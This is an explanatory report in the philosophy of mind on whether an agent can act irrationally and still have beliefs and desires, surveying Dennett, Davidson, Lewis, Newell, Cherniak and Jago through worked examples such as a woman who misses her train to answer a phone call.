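# Whether an Agent Can Act Irrationally and Still Have Beliefs and Desires

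## What it means to act irrationally while having beliefs and desires

People ordinarily explain what someone does by citing their beliefs and desires. Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations can apply to an agent that behaves irrationally, and if so, how irrational the agent can be. On one influential view, an agent must be rational to some degree to have beliefs, though some adherents require a good deal of rationality and others a bare minimum. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels argue against this view in *Delusions and Madmen*, and count Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis among its prominent adherents. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman defends a rival position based on the agent's internal organisation. In *Semantics in an intelligent control system* (1994), he describes a mind as a self-modifying control system with several levels of control. Such a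 system could presumably have beliefs and desires and still sometimes act against them.

Suppose a woman hurrying along a station platform wants to catch her train and believes it is leaving now. Her phone is ringing in her bag, and she knows it can wait. She stops to answer it anyway and misses the train.

A belief is a state that represents how things are and can guide what the agent does, while a desire is a state that represents how things are to be and can move the agent to bring that about. Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, describes this contrast as a difference in direction of fit. Her belief that the pub serves an excellent Riesling is true if the pub serves one, and her desire for a glass of it this evening is satisfied if she gets the glass.

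We explain an action by reasons when we cite a belief and a desire that show why it appealed to the agent. The woman hurried because she wanted to catch the train and believed that it was about to leave. She also had a reason to stop and answer the call, since she wanted to know who was calling and believed that answering would tell her. So an irrational action can be done for a reason. Stopping was irrational because, by her own standards, she had a much better reason to keep walking. An action is irrational if it goes against what the agent's own beliefs and desires, taken together, favour.

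Some definitions of desire limit how irrationally an agent can act while still having desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes one from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This definition allows for the woman on the platform, because a disposition can fail to show itself on a given occasion, as a fragile glass can survive a fall. But it rules out a desire with no tendency at all to produce suitable action. The earlier definition is weaker, since it requires only that a desire *can* move the agent and leaves open how reliably it has to do so.

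### Error, irrationality, reflex and the absence of a mind

Acting on a false belief can look like acting irrationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of someone who wants a gin and tonic, mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, and mixes it with tonic. The result is horrible, but her action fits her beliefs and desires. Acting in ignorance can look irrational too. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* discusses Lois, whose fish contains salmonella. This is a decisive reason for her not to eat the fish, but she does not know about it, so she is not irrational if she eats it.

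Whether an action is irrational in the strict sense depends on what the agent actually believes. The case philosophers have studied most is akrasia, which is acting against one's better judgement. Sullivan-Bissett, adapting an account by Robert Audi, gives four conditions that together suffice for it: the agent does one thing intentionally, has judged that another would be better, has not abandoned that judgement, and is aware both of having made it and of still holding it. Her example is Fred, who has an important meeting with clients and knows that rain is likely. He judges that he had better take his umbrella, but leaves it at home because it is bright pink and spoils the look of his suit.

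If Fred merely forgets to pick up the umbrella, Sullivan-Bissett does not count him as akratic, because he has not left it behind intentionally, although what he does is still inconsistent with his judgement. The same is true if he has forgotten that he ever made the judgement. It is harder to say whether a lapse of this kind is irrational in the wider sense. That seems to depend on whether Fred still has a belief while he is at the front door and cannot recall it.

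An action can also be akratic without being irrational. Audi describes a strict father, John, who judges that he should punish his daughter by cancelling her Saturday outing, but when the time comes he looks into her eyes and lets her off with a rebuke. He acts against his better judgement, but he also firmly believes that he must be a reasonable parent, and he knows that the punishment would hurt her and provoke a rebellion. Audi concludes that John acted rationally, because his judgement had left out weighty reasons that he himself accepted. If Audi is right, whether an action is irrational depends on all of the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent's own judgement is only evidence of which action they support.

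A reflex differs from an irrational action. Suppose the ringing startles the woman, so that she flinches and drops her ticket. The flinch may make her miss the train, just as the call did, but she had no reason for flinching, not even a bad one, and it would be odd to call it irrational. The philosopher Susan Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, distinguishes the personal level, where we make sense of an action through mental states that are coherent and subject to norms, from the subpersonal level, where explanations do not use such states. The flinch has an explanation only at the subpersonal level. Answering the phone has one at both levels, though reaching for a ringing phone out of long habit is closer to the flinch than this contrast suggests.

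Sullivan-Bissett points out that "rational" and "irrational" are contraries, meaning that nothing can be both but something can be neither. A stone is neither, and so are some things that creatures with minds do, such as her singing an Elton John song on the drive to work. Unlike her, a stone could never do anything rational or irrational. Since a stone is never irrational and yet has no beliefs or desires, the absence of irrationality is not evidence of having them. The disputed claim is therefore only that having beliefs and desires requires being rational.

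### Three ways of being rational

Instrumental rationality means choosing what one believes will serve one's desires. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to do nothing to help herself quit.

On the usual account, a rational belief rests on sufficient evidence and is revised when the evidence turns against it. In Sullivan-Bissett's example, Katie keeps believing that her wife is faithful despite late nights and phone calls at odd hours, so her belief meets neither condition.

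Coherence is the absence of conflict among one's attitudes. Kiesewetter and Worsnip imagine someone who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. One can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about the eggs. Their practical example is someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on her bike now, but does not intend to get on her bike.

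A person can do well in one of these respects and badly in another. If the bottle smelled strongly of petrol, the drinker's belief was a poor response to her evidence, but her action still cohered with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a smoker who desires health most but, out of habit, intends to have a cigarette and so intends to light up. Lighting up coheres with his intention to smoke but conflicts with his desires as a whole. None of these respects concerns whether a person's ends are good, so a madman who wants nuclear war above all and presses the button he knows will start it is coherent in this sense.

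The strict definition of instrumental incoherence is hard to satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires that a person intend an end, believe that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means now, and yet not intend that means. A student who intends to earn a doctorate is not incoherent if she doesn't yet intend to file the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. Likewise, if the woman on the platform gave up her intention to catch the train as she reached for the phone, she was not incoherent by this definition, though she still acted against the balance of her desires.

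Suppose catching the train is worth 10 to her and finding out at once who is calling is worth 2. She puts her chance of catching the train at 0.9 if she walks on and 0.1 if she answers. Given her beliefs and desires, the value of each option is the chance of catching the train times 10, plus 2 if she answers.

| Option | From the train | From the call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
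| Answer the phone | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 2 | 3 |

She answers even though she ranks walking on 6 points higher, so she acts irrationally. If she instead believed, wrongly, that the train leaves in ten minutes, she might put her chance of catching it at 0.9 whatever she does. Answering would then come to 9 + 2 = 11, against 9 for walking on. Answering would be perfectly rational, even though she would still miss the train.

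One could resist the verdict in the original case by arguing that the phone call may have been worth more to her than 2. Answering is the rational choice if the call is worth more than 8, and someone convinced that people always do what they most want will take her stopping as proof that it was. No behaviour could refute this view, because it assigns values to her options based on whatever she does, so that her action always turns out rational. But the view then adds nothing to what her behaviour already showed. To call her irrational in a meaningful sense, one needs evidence of her ranking other than the action itself, such as what she said on the way to the station, how she chooses on other days, or whether she curses when the doors close. Such evidence is usually available but seldom decisive.

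### Five versions of the requirement

Almost everyone agrees that an agent with beliefs *ought* to be rational. Smithies and colleagues accept this norm, and think it may well be a conceptual truth. What they reject is the descriptive claim that an agent with beliefs must in fact *be* rational to some extent. The woman on the platform breaks the norm, and she can break it only because she has the belief and the desire that her action offends against. The dispute is over the descriptive claim, which comes in at least five versions:

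1. Every action of an agent with beliefs and desires is rational.
2. Most of its actions are rational.
3. Some of its actions are rational.
4. The agent has a rational design, whatever it actually does.
5. An interpreter has to assume that the agent is rational in order to find out what it believes and wants.

Version 1 is the only version that a single irrational act would refute. Some philosophers have defended something like it, arguing that akrasia is impossible because anyone who really judged one action better would, other things being equal, perform it. Sullivan-Bissett reports a consensus in the recent literature that akrasia is possible and that it is irrational when it occurs, though Audi disputes the second claim. Smithies and colleagues observe that if having beliefs required perfect rationality, humans would have none, and that hardly anyone thinks it does.

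Version 2 depends on a way of counting actions that nobody has supplied. A walk to the station could count as one rational action or several hundred. Experiments on reasoning face a similar difficulty, because the share of rational answers varies enormously with the questions asked. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, people have to say which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule of the form "if a then b", and Sullivan-Bissett notes that more than 90 per cent get it wrong. When Richard Griggs and James Cox used a rule about the legal drinking age, 75 per cent got it right.

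Version 3 avoids the counting, but it may have little content. Smithies and colleagues state the corresponding thesis about belief as the claim that anyone who has beliefs is "rational enough to meet some minimal standard", and they press its defenders to say how much rationality is enough. They think the answer can be vague, but that without one the thesis risks being empty.

The design claim, version 4, is independent of the first three, because a rationally designed machine could malfunction constantly and a badly designed one could act sensibly by luck. In *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, Stich (2011) quotes Dennett as saying that when we predict a chess computer's move by working out what a good move would be, we assume both that the machine is not malfunctioning and that its design or programming is rational. Psychologists similarly distinguish performance errors, which come from limits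 of time, memory and attention, from competence errors, which come from defects in the reasoning ability itself. Smithies and colleagues can hardly think of a current research programme that finds human competence free of such defects when judged by logic and probability theory. So for human beings to satisfy version 4, it would have to require only an approximately rational design.

Versions 1 to 4 are claims about what mental states are, or at least what a thing must be like to have them, while version 5 is about how anyone could know of them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people typically treat rationality as a prerequisite for reading behaviour as the expression of mental states, because to attribute a belief is to expect the agent to act rationally on it. Mason, Sripada and Stich doubt this in *Philosophy of Psychology*. They say that research on how people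 attribute mental states offers little evidence that considerations of rationality play a role, and that in daily life nobody has trouble attributing inconsistent beliefs to a neighbour. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that interpreters assume perfect rationality, but a weaker one against a modest version 5, since we usually credit the inconsistent neighbour with many other beliefs that fit together well enough.

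Even if version 5 is true, none of the other four follows from it. A doctor who reads a fever off a thermometer has to assume that the thermometer works, but the patient can have a fever even if it is broken. Similarly, an agent might have beliefs that no interpreter could discover because its behaviour was too disordered to reveal them. To get from version 5 to a claim about what beliefs are, we also need the premise that there is nothing more to having a belief than what a well-placed interpreter would attribute.

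## The case that beliefs and desires require rationality

Some philosophers have defended the premise that a well-placed interpreter could discover everything there is to know about someone's beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views. A realist thinks that asking whether a person has a particular belief is like asking whether they have caught a particular virus. The answer is an objective fact about what is inside them, though an observer can often guess it very reliably. An interpretationist thinks it is more like asking whether the person has style or talent. Nobody has a style that every competent judge would miss. If belief is like style in this respect, and interpreters cannot find beliefs without assuming rationality, then a creature too irrational to interpret has no beliefs.

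### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's standard example is a chess-playing computer, and *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011) quotes his account of three ways to predict its next move. From the physical stance, one works out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to try it. From the design stance, one works out the move from the program, assuming that nothing breaks down. From the intentional stance, one ignores the program too and asks what a good move would be, given the information the computer has about the position.

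Suppose the computer's opponent leaves her queen undefended where a knight can take it. An engineer could predict the capture by going through the program line by line. A spectator who knows only the rules of chess can predict it immediately by treating the computer as if it wanted to win and believed the queen was undefended. If the machine is faulty or its program is poor, he will have to use the design stance or the physical stance instead.

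Dennett calls anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict in this way an intentional system. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he required only that the predictions work "at least sometimes". He later gave a rule for making them, quoted in *Belief and Bounded Rationality* (Jago 2006). First we decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. Then we work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally we predict that it will act to further its goals based on its beliefs. An agent ought to believe the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. It ought to want what its biological needs call for, such as food and security, and whatever it considers a good way to get them.

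Anyone who applies this rule to the woman on the platform will conclude that she believes the train is leaving, because she can see it leaving, and that she wants to catch it. They will then predict that she walks on. She stops instead, and Dennett would treat this as a breakdown that the intentional stance cannot explain.

Applying the rule requires no knowledge of what goes on inside the agent. Dennett imagines two robots that both behave like a woman named Mary. Ruth's internal processes model Mary's as closely as you like, while Sally produces the same actions with a quite different program. Mary's beliefs and desires predict both robots' actions equally well, so the robots are equivalent from the intentional stance. Sloman distrusts the stance for this reason, because he thinks that mental states depend on how an agent is built. Dennett regards it as a strength. According to Stich, Dennett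 wants to protect the idea that people are responsible for what they do. If believing that snow is white meant being in a certain brain state or running a certain program, scientists might discover that people share no such state or program, and it would seem to follow that nobody believes that snow is white. But no such discovery could show that people are not intentional systems.

Dennett clearly holds version 5 of the requirement, that an interpreter has to assume rationality. He also thinks that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon" (quoted by Jago), but one that can be discerned only by adopting the predictive strategy and confirmed only by the strategy's success. A strategy that failed most of the time would not be successful, so he seems committed to version 2 as well, that most of a believer's actions are rational. His remark that the intentional stance assumes a rational program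 sounds like version 4, the claim about design, but a rational design in his sense is just one that produces rational behaviour, since Sally's program can be as odd as you like provided that she acts like Mary.

The move from version 5 to version 2 depends on his view of what a belief is. A realist can agree that the intentional stance is the best way to predict people and still hold that its success is only a symptom of their beliefs. Someone could then have beliefs without the symptom, just as someone can have a virus without a fever. An interpretationist will answer that nobody has isolated what causes the symptom in the case of belief. But interpretationism has problems too. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's sketch of an emerging consensus among interpretivists that, strictly speaking, there are "no such things as beliefs, desires,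 or other intentional phenomena", although talk of them is practically indispensable. If that is right, rationality is a condition for such talk to be useful, but strictly speaking nothing has beliefs, however rational it is.

One might also defend version 2 by appeal to evolution. Stich attributes to Dennett the argument that natural selection favours true beliefs, and therefore ways of thinking that produce them, so evolved creatures will mostly think rationally. Stich replies that false beliefs are sometimes more useful than true ones. If an animal falls ill once and from then on believes that everything resembling what it ate is poisonous, it will have many false beliefs but a good chance of surviving. This is a stronger objection to the claim about true beliefs than to version 2, since it is rational to avoid food that one believes to be poisonous. A more basic problem is that the argument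 shows at most that evolved creatures with beliefs happen to be rational, whereas the requirement is that they must be.

Dennett's rule for desires is harder to defend. Stich describes Brown, who collects worthless spiders that he does not even find pretty. Brown dislikes heat, but he spends his holiday in Nevada hunting for a desert species. It is implausible that he *ought* to want that spider, so by the rule he does not want it. A defender of the rationality requirement can drop this part of the rule, because the requirement concerns how an agent's actions relate to its beliefs and desires. Given that Brown wants the spider, going to Nevada is a sensible way to get it.

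### Newell's principle of rationality

In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) turns this connection into a law. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, from electronic devices and circuits up to programs. The computer processes voltages at the circuit level and symbols at the program level, and different laws describe its behaviour at each. Above the program level Newell adds a knowledge level, at which the system is an agent with goals, knowledge and a body that can act. The law of behaviour at this level is the principle of rationality, which is that an agent selects an action if it knows that doing so will bring about something it has as a goal.

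At other levels, an observer predicts behaviour from structure, such as how a circuit's components connect. An agent at the knowledge level has almost no structure, because Newell defined the level so that an observer can ignore structure. The woman on the platform knows that the train is leaving and that walking on will get her to it, and she wants to catch it. Without the principle, an observer cannot infer from these facts what she will do, and more facts about her knowledge and goals would not help. The observer needs a rule that leads from knowledge and goals to action.

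A perverse rule, such as that agents always choose the action they know will defeat their goals, would also yield predictions. But an agent that followed this rule would be hard to distinguish from one that had the opposite goals and pursued them sensibly. An observer who is free to choose which goals to ascribe will naturally prefer the second description.

The principle does not require the agent to choose the best action. If several actions lead to a goal, all of them become candidates, and if the agent has two goals, the candidates are the actions that serve both. The woman on the platform has no action that serves both of her goals, because walking on will not tell her who is calling and answering will make her miss the train. Newell has to add preferences among goals before his theory implies anything about what she will do.

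Even then, the knowledge level leaves much undetermined. Newell cites Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides her rival, and signals to her lover which one to open. The reader never learns which she chose. Newell argues that a complete account of her knowledge would not settle it, because her goals conflict and there may be no higher principle to reconcile them. He calls the knowledge level radically incomplete, meaning that one may be able to describe entire ranges of behaviour only at the level of the program.

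Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. He does not require knowledge to be true, so it includes what philosophers call belief. On this definition, an agent has whatever knowledge an observer can ascribe to it in this way, and Newell finds it unclear in what sense a system without rationality could have knowledge. But the definition cannot settle whether the beliefs that people ordinarily talk about are knowledge in his sense. One of his examples is the question "If you know that 2 + 2 = 4, why did you write 5?" Someone who asks this expects people to act on what they know, but does not conclude from the mistake that the other person doesn't know what 2 + 2 is.

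Kirsh (1983), in *Representation and Rationality*, defends the view that states of knowledge are real and do not depend on an observer. He builds on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, on which a speaker can know the rules of a grammar without being able to use them fully. If knowledge in general is like this, an agent could know a good deal and still show little rational behaviour.

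Newell's idealised agent satisfies version 1, since every action the theory covers is rational. But he thinks the knowledge level only approximates real agents, with no guarantee of how much of their behaviour it covers. So for real agents he holds no more than version 3, that some of their actions are rational. He thinks he and Dennett are trying to characterise exactly the same class of systems, although he takes the levels of description to be real and Dennett takes them to depend on the observer.

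### Davidson's argument from interpretation

Donald Davidson gave the requirement its most ambitious defence, in "Mental Events" (1970) and several later essays. One can set out his argument in five steps:

1. A belief has the content it has because of its relations to other beliefs.
2. The evidence for what people believe is what they say and do, and this always fits more than one combination of beliefs, desires and meanings.
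3. An interpreter can choose among these combinations only by assuming that the person's attitudes are largely coherent and their beliefs largely true.
4. A fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a person believes.
5. So a creature whose attitudes form no largely coherent pattern has no attitudes at all.

Holism is the idea that contents depend on one another. Davidson illustrates it with the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. He wonders whether someone who does not believe that the earth is a large, solid body circling a hot star is thinking about the earth at all. The woman on the platform may have many odd beliefs about trains. But if she did not believe that the train was about to move, or that it would be somewhere else afterwards, or that it would leave behind anyone still on the platform, it would be hard to say what made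 her belief a belief that the train was *leaving*.

Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter assumes that a speaker's beliefs are generally coherent and true. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. Either your friend has misjudged the position of the mast, or he uses the word "yawl" for ketches. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently. To reach this conclusion, you have to assume that his beliefs about what he sees are generally true. If you assumed nothing about his beliefs, his words could mean anything, and you can't infer his beliefs from his words without assuming something about what they mean.

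This might show only that charity is useful, in the way that trusting a thermometer is useful. Davidson wants to show a closer connection between rationality and having beliefs and desires, and he compares rationality to the principles behind the measurement of length. If one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. Nobody discovered this by measuring rods. If three rods seemed to violate the rule, we would suspect the measurements, and if rods violated it constantly, we could no longer make sense of assigning lengths to them. Davidson thinks we likewise could not make sense of assigning beliefs and desires to a creature that constantly violated the norms of rationality.

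One might object that real lengths never violate the rule, whereas people contradict themselves all the time. Davidson can reply that *measured* lengths sometimes violate it, when the differences are too small for the instrument to detect, and that we tolerate this because nearly all the other measurements agree. But this reply helps only if a person's contradictions are like measurement errors, and leaving an umbrella at home because it is pink is more than a measurement error.

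Davidson explains such cases better by arguing that we can identify irrationality only against a background of rationality. To conclude that Fred acted against his own judgement, we have to be sure that he thinks rain is likely, believes umbrellas keep off rain and wants to arrive dry. These attitudes are all sensible, and they fit together. If we took them away one by one, his action would conflict with fewer and fewer of his attitudes, and eventually we could not call it irrational. On this view, an irrational act is evidence that the agent is mostly rational, so a single akratic act is compatible with the rationality requirement.

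The argument is weakest in its move from holism to rationality. Holism shows that a belief must have some systematic relations to other beliefs, but not that these relations must be rational. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy, and expects heads because the last five tosses were tails, reasons badly but in a regular way, and we know what he believes partly because we know the mistake. Davidson would reply that we recognise his belief as one about coins because he reasons well about them in other respects. That is plausible for the gambler, but it would take a further argument to show that no creature could have beliefs related throughout by regular mistakes.

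The claim about the fully informed interpreter is also open to dispute. Davidson supports it by pointing out that people learn a language from what others can observe, so what a speaker means cannot be hidden from every possible observer. This is a good reason to accept the claim about meaning, but it extends to belief only if belief is closely tied to language. Davidson thinks it is, and concludes that creatures without language have no beliefs. Anyone who thinks a dog can believe there is a cat in the tree has a reason to reject extending the claim to belief.

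Davidson thus argues from version 5 to something like version 2. His conclusion covers the coherence of all an agent's attitudes as well as the rationality of its actions, and he doesn't specify how much coherence is enough.

The current textbook position is more modest. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry presents the claim that rationality is essential to the idea that people's utterances are meaningful and not gibberish as a further step that some philosophers take. The entry acknowledges experiments in which people repeatedly violate logic and probability theory, and describes current work modeling thought as rational subject to severe limits on computation. But it warns against giving up rational models entirely, partly because attributing mental states of any kind without some assumption of rationality "seems unjustified". This reason supports only version 5, since it concerns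 what we are justified in attributing.

### Lewis's definition of "belief"

David Lewis reaches the requirement without mentioning interpreters. Smithies and colleagues reconstruct his argument from the meanings of theoretical terms, such as "gluon". To be a gluon, according to Lewis, is to play the causal role that particle physics associates with gluons. Physicists had to find out whether anything plays this role, but it is true by definition that gluons play it if they exist. Lewis then applies the same idea to belief:

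1. A theory defines its terms by the causal roles that it specifies for them.
2. Everyone implicitly knows a theory, folk psychology, and uses it to predict and explain behaviour.
3. "Belief" and "desire" are terms of folk psychology.
4. According to folk psychology, beliefs play a role that they could play only in someone with a minimum of rationality.
5. So it is true by definition that anyone with beliefs is at least minimally rational.

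According to folk psychology, perception and reasoning cause beliefs, beliefs about what is valuable cause desires, and beliefs and desires together cause actions. Folk psychology involves rationality because these causes are also reasons. Seeing rain, for example, usually causes the belief that it is raining and is also a good reason for it. Lewis writes that folk psychology "credits us with a modicum of rationality in our acting, believing, and desiring". He denies that having beliefs requires ideal rationality, so he holds version 3. In later work he applied the requirement to communities instead of individuals.

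Lewis starts from what the word "belief" means, so he does not have to infer the nature of belief from facts about interpretation. He does not have to be an interpretationist either. He conceives of beliefs as internal states that cause behaviour, and whether someone has them does not depend on interpretation. His argument is therefore the most useful of the four for a realist who wants to keep the rationality requirement, and refuting Dennett and Davidson would not be enough to refute that requirement.

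The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the premises, such as the premise that the role of belief includes rationality. People know that they reason badly when they are drunk, tired or emotional, and Smithies and colleagues point out that this knowledge is part of folk psychology. If folk psychology defines belief, its account of our typical mistakes may belong in the definition as much as its account of our typical successes. Still, a definition that included both could require a modicum of rationality, which is all that Lewis wants.

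Smithies and colleagues deny that a theory for predicting behaviour defines belief. They think we also understand belief from our own case, because we experience our beliefs as feelings of conviction. They claim that we can conceive of whole communities of madmen whose beliefs are not even minimally rational. If so, beliefs are not minimally rational by definition. Lewis could reply that such people would have feelings of conviction but no beliefs. Whether he would be right seems to depend on whether a feeling of conviction is enough for belief if it never guides what someone infers or does. This report defines belief as a state that represents how things are and *can* guide action. The madmen might have beliefs in this sense, because a state can have that capacity and seldom exercise it well.

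### Agents with limited reasoning

An agent that believed everything it rationally ought to believe would believe all the logical consequences of its beliefs, which no human does. Stich imagines Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to halt an operation that ends in an explosion. Oscar's data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of trouble. But nobody could have known about the entailment at the time, because the proof depends on a theorem discovered six months later. Oscar was not to blame for the explosion, but he would have been if he had believed all the consequences of his data.

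Jago objects to Dennett's rule. A chess player with a minute left may miss a winning sequence that follows from the rules and the position. Under Dennett's rule, he ought to know about the sequence, so we would predict that he plays it. We would also expect a student who wants to answer correctly to do very well in her first logic exam, and credit anyone who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory with belief in every theorem. People who fall short of these predictions are not malfunctioning. The chess player can even explain his move by saying that he would have found the win with more time. Jago concludes that we should not ascribe beliefs that an agent could not assent to, given its cognitive limits.

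The objection also applies to Newell, who accepts that an agent described at the knowledge level knows everything it could infer from what it knows. He admits that this is a poor way to predict whether someone will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, though a good way to predict that they can find their bedroom. He relies on a description of the agent's program to explain how much of its knowledge it can use in the time available. The objection does not apply to Lewis, because he requires so little rationality, or to the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who requires an agent to make only some of the inferences that its beliefs call for.

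Dennett suggests starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards as circumstances dictate. Jago looks for a principled way to do this and does not find one. One proposal, from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, still credits agents with believing every truth of propositional logic, however long. Another is to discard the beliefs that take the most steps to justify. But when an agent believes *p*, *q* and "if *p* then *q*", an interpreter often cannot tell which of these the agent inferred from the others, and so cannot count the steps.

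Jago's remedy is to build upwards from an agent's minimal beliefs, which are those that its observations justify directly. The interpreter chooses the rules of inference that the agent is likely to use. Each application of a rule adds one new belief, so the possible lines of reasoning branch out from the minimal beliefs. The interpreter then looks for the smallest number of steps, δ, that yields a set of beliefs that would explain what the agent does, and credits the agent with whatever it could infer in δ steps. In Jago's notation, the agent believes φ if and only if ◇<sup>δ</sup>φ is true at the starting point, meaning that some chain of δ inferences leads to a state that includes φ.

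Suppose, for simplicity, that the woman on the platform starts with the belief that the guard has raised his flag and with three conditional beliefs. Suppose also that she reasons only by modus ponens, the rule that leads from "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" to "*q*".

| Steps | Conditional belief used | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the guard has raised his flag, the doors are about to close. | The doors are about to close. |
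| 2 | If the doors are about to close, anyone who stops will miss the train. | Anyone who stops will miss the train. |
| 3 | If anyone who stops will miss the train, the man tying his shoelace will miss it. | The man tying his shoelace will miss the train. |

If she walks past her ringing phone, we can explain this by her belief that anyone who stops will miss the train. That takes two steps, so δ is 2, and we do not count her as believing that the man will miss the train.

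The result depends on the choice of rules. If every valid inference counted as a single step, she would believe all the consequences of her beliefs. It is also odd to say that she believes that anyone who stops will miss the train, and that if so the man will miss it, but not that he will miss it. Jago accepts this, and compares it to drawing a sharp line between red and orange patches. A more serious difficulty is that people reason further about some subjects than others. An expert in quantum physics, for example, may have given little thought to ethics. Jago deals with this by excluding lines of reasoning that move too far from the topic.

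His remedy removes the excess beliefs by relaxing only what rationality requires of inference between beliefs. The requirements on action stay in place, because the interpreter fixes δ by asking which beliefs would make sense of what the agent did. Suppose the woman stops to answer the phone. Using this method, an interpreter could set δ at 1 and conclude that she had not yet worked out that stopping would make her miss the train. That would excuse her, just as the missing theorem excuses Oscar. Yet she may have worked it out and stopped anyway. Jago allows irrational explanations when the evidence strongly favours them, and there could be such evidence here, for instance if she muttered "I'm going to miss it" as she reached into her bag.

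## The case that a minimum of rationality is enough

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asks how rational a creature must be to have beliefs and desires at all. He answers that it must be somewhat rational but can fall far short of perfection. He relaxes the requirements on action as well as on inference, so his account allows for a woman who knows she will miss her train if she stops, and stops anyway. Few people would dispute his general answer, but it is hard to say what "somewhat" means.

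### Perfect rationality and none at all

In "A Scandal in Bohemia", Sherlock Holmes wants to know where an opponent has hidden a photograph. Watson throws a smoke bomb into the room and shouts "fire", and Holmes watches the opponent run in to rescue the photograph. Holmes could predict this because he assumed that his opponent wanted to keep the photograph and believed fire would destroy it. Cherniak points out that he relies on similar predictions when he steps onto a pedestrian crossing and risks his life on his judgment of what a driver sees and wants. He thinks a theory of belief has to explain why such predictions succeed.

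The theory that people believe all and only what they would affirm cannot explain how we predict people's actions from their beliefs. Bertrand Russell held a version of this theory, in which to believe something is to have it come to mind with a feeling of assent. Such a theory does not require people to infer anything from their beliefs, avoid contradicting themselves or act on what they believe. If it were true, Holmes could have used his opponent's belief that the house was on fire to predict what she might say about it, but not where she would run.

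The opposite extreme is the theory that an agent does everything that is apparently appropriate, meaning everything that, according to its beliefs, would tend to satisfy its desires. On this theory, a single lapse of memory would show that Holmes's opponent had no beliefs. The theory would exclude even people who were never careless, because an agent would have to work out every action that was apparently appropriate. Many people have wanted all their lives to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the accepted axioms of number theory. If it does, an ideal agent with the same curiosity would have proved it. Humans are in what Cherniak calls the finitary predicament because their time and cognitive capacities have fixed limits, and so is any creature that could use the resources of the whole galaxy until the heat death of the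 universe.

Perfect consistency is just as unattainable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports an estimate from Cherniak's later book that an ultra-fast supercomputer would take 20 billion years to check 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. The entry describes the task as checking about 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup> pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The larger figure is 2<sup>140</sup>, the number of ways to assign "true" or "false" to 140 sentences, and it doubles with each additional belief.

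Cherniak thinks the ideal agent is often more like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, than like the ideal gas in physics, a harmless simplification to which an economist might compare it. Real gases roughly obey the ideal gas laws, but when finding the best action is as hard as proving Goldbach's conjecture, people may choose it no more often than they would by chance. It would also be irrational for them to try to be ideal agents, since someone who stopped on a crossing to check her beliefs for consistency would soon be killed by a car.

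### The condition between them

People do successfully predict one another's actions from beliefs and desires, which they could not do if belief required perfect rationality or none. Cherniak concludes that we already use a requirement in between, and that we should. An agent with a given set of beliefs and desires would attempt "some, but not necessarily all, of those actions which are apparently appropriate". He derives similar conditions for inference and consistency:

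| | An ideal agent would | An agent must at least |
|---|---|---|
| Action | attempt every apparently appropriate action | attempt some of them |
| Inference | make every sound inference from its beliefs that is apparently appropriate | make some of them |
| Consistency | eliminate any inconsistency that arose in its beliefs | eliminate some of them |

An inference is "apparently appropriate" if, from the agent's own point of view, it would help in choosing what to do. An agent that inferred "*p* and *p*" from "*p*", then "*p* and *p* and *p*", and so on, would reason soundly forever and still fail the inference condition. Agents cannot select the useful inferences entirely by reasoning, since they would have to select that reasoning too, and so on. Cherniak supposes that unconscious mechanisms do most of the selecting, and that these mechanisms come from learning or natural selection.

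The consistency condition covers both open contradictions and hidden inconsistencies, such as believing "*p*", "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*". Without this condition, each of an agent's beliefs might conflict with another of its beliefs, and we could never tell which of the two the agent would act on.

Given enough time, a creature that moved at random would do something appropriate to any set of beliefs and desires. Cherniak therefore adds that an agent must refrain from enough of the actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires. The conditions also concern what the agent would do in other circumstances, so a lucky run of sensible behaviour does not satisfy them. He proposes them as necessary for having beliefs and leaves open whether they are sufficient.

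An agent ought to do more than the minimum that having beliefs requires. To be pragmatically rational in Cherniak's sense, an agent must make all the inferences that are both feasible for it and apparently useful, and no others. To have beliefs, it needs to make only some of these inferences. An agent can therefore reason or act worse than it should and still have the beliefs that make its conduct irrational.

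### A camper below a dam

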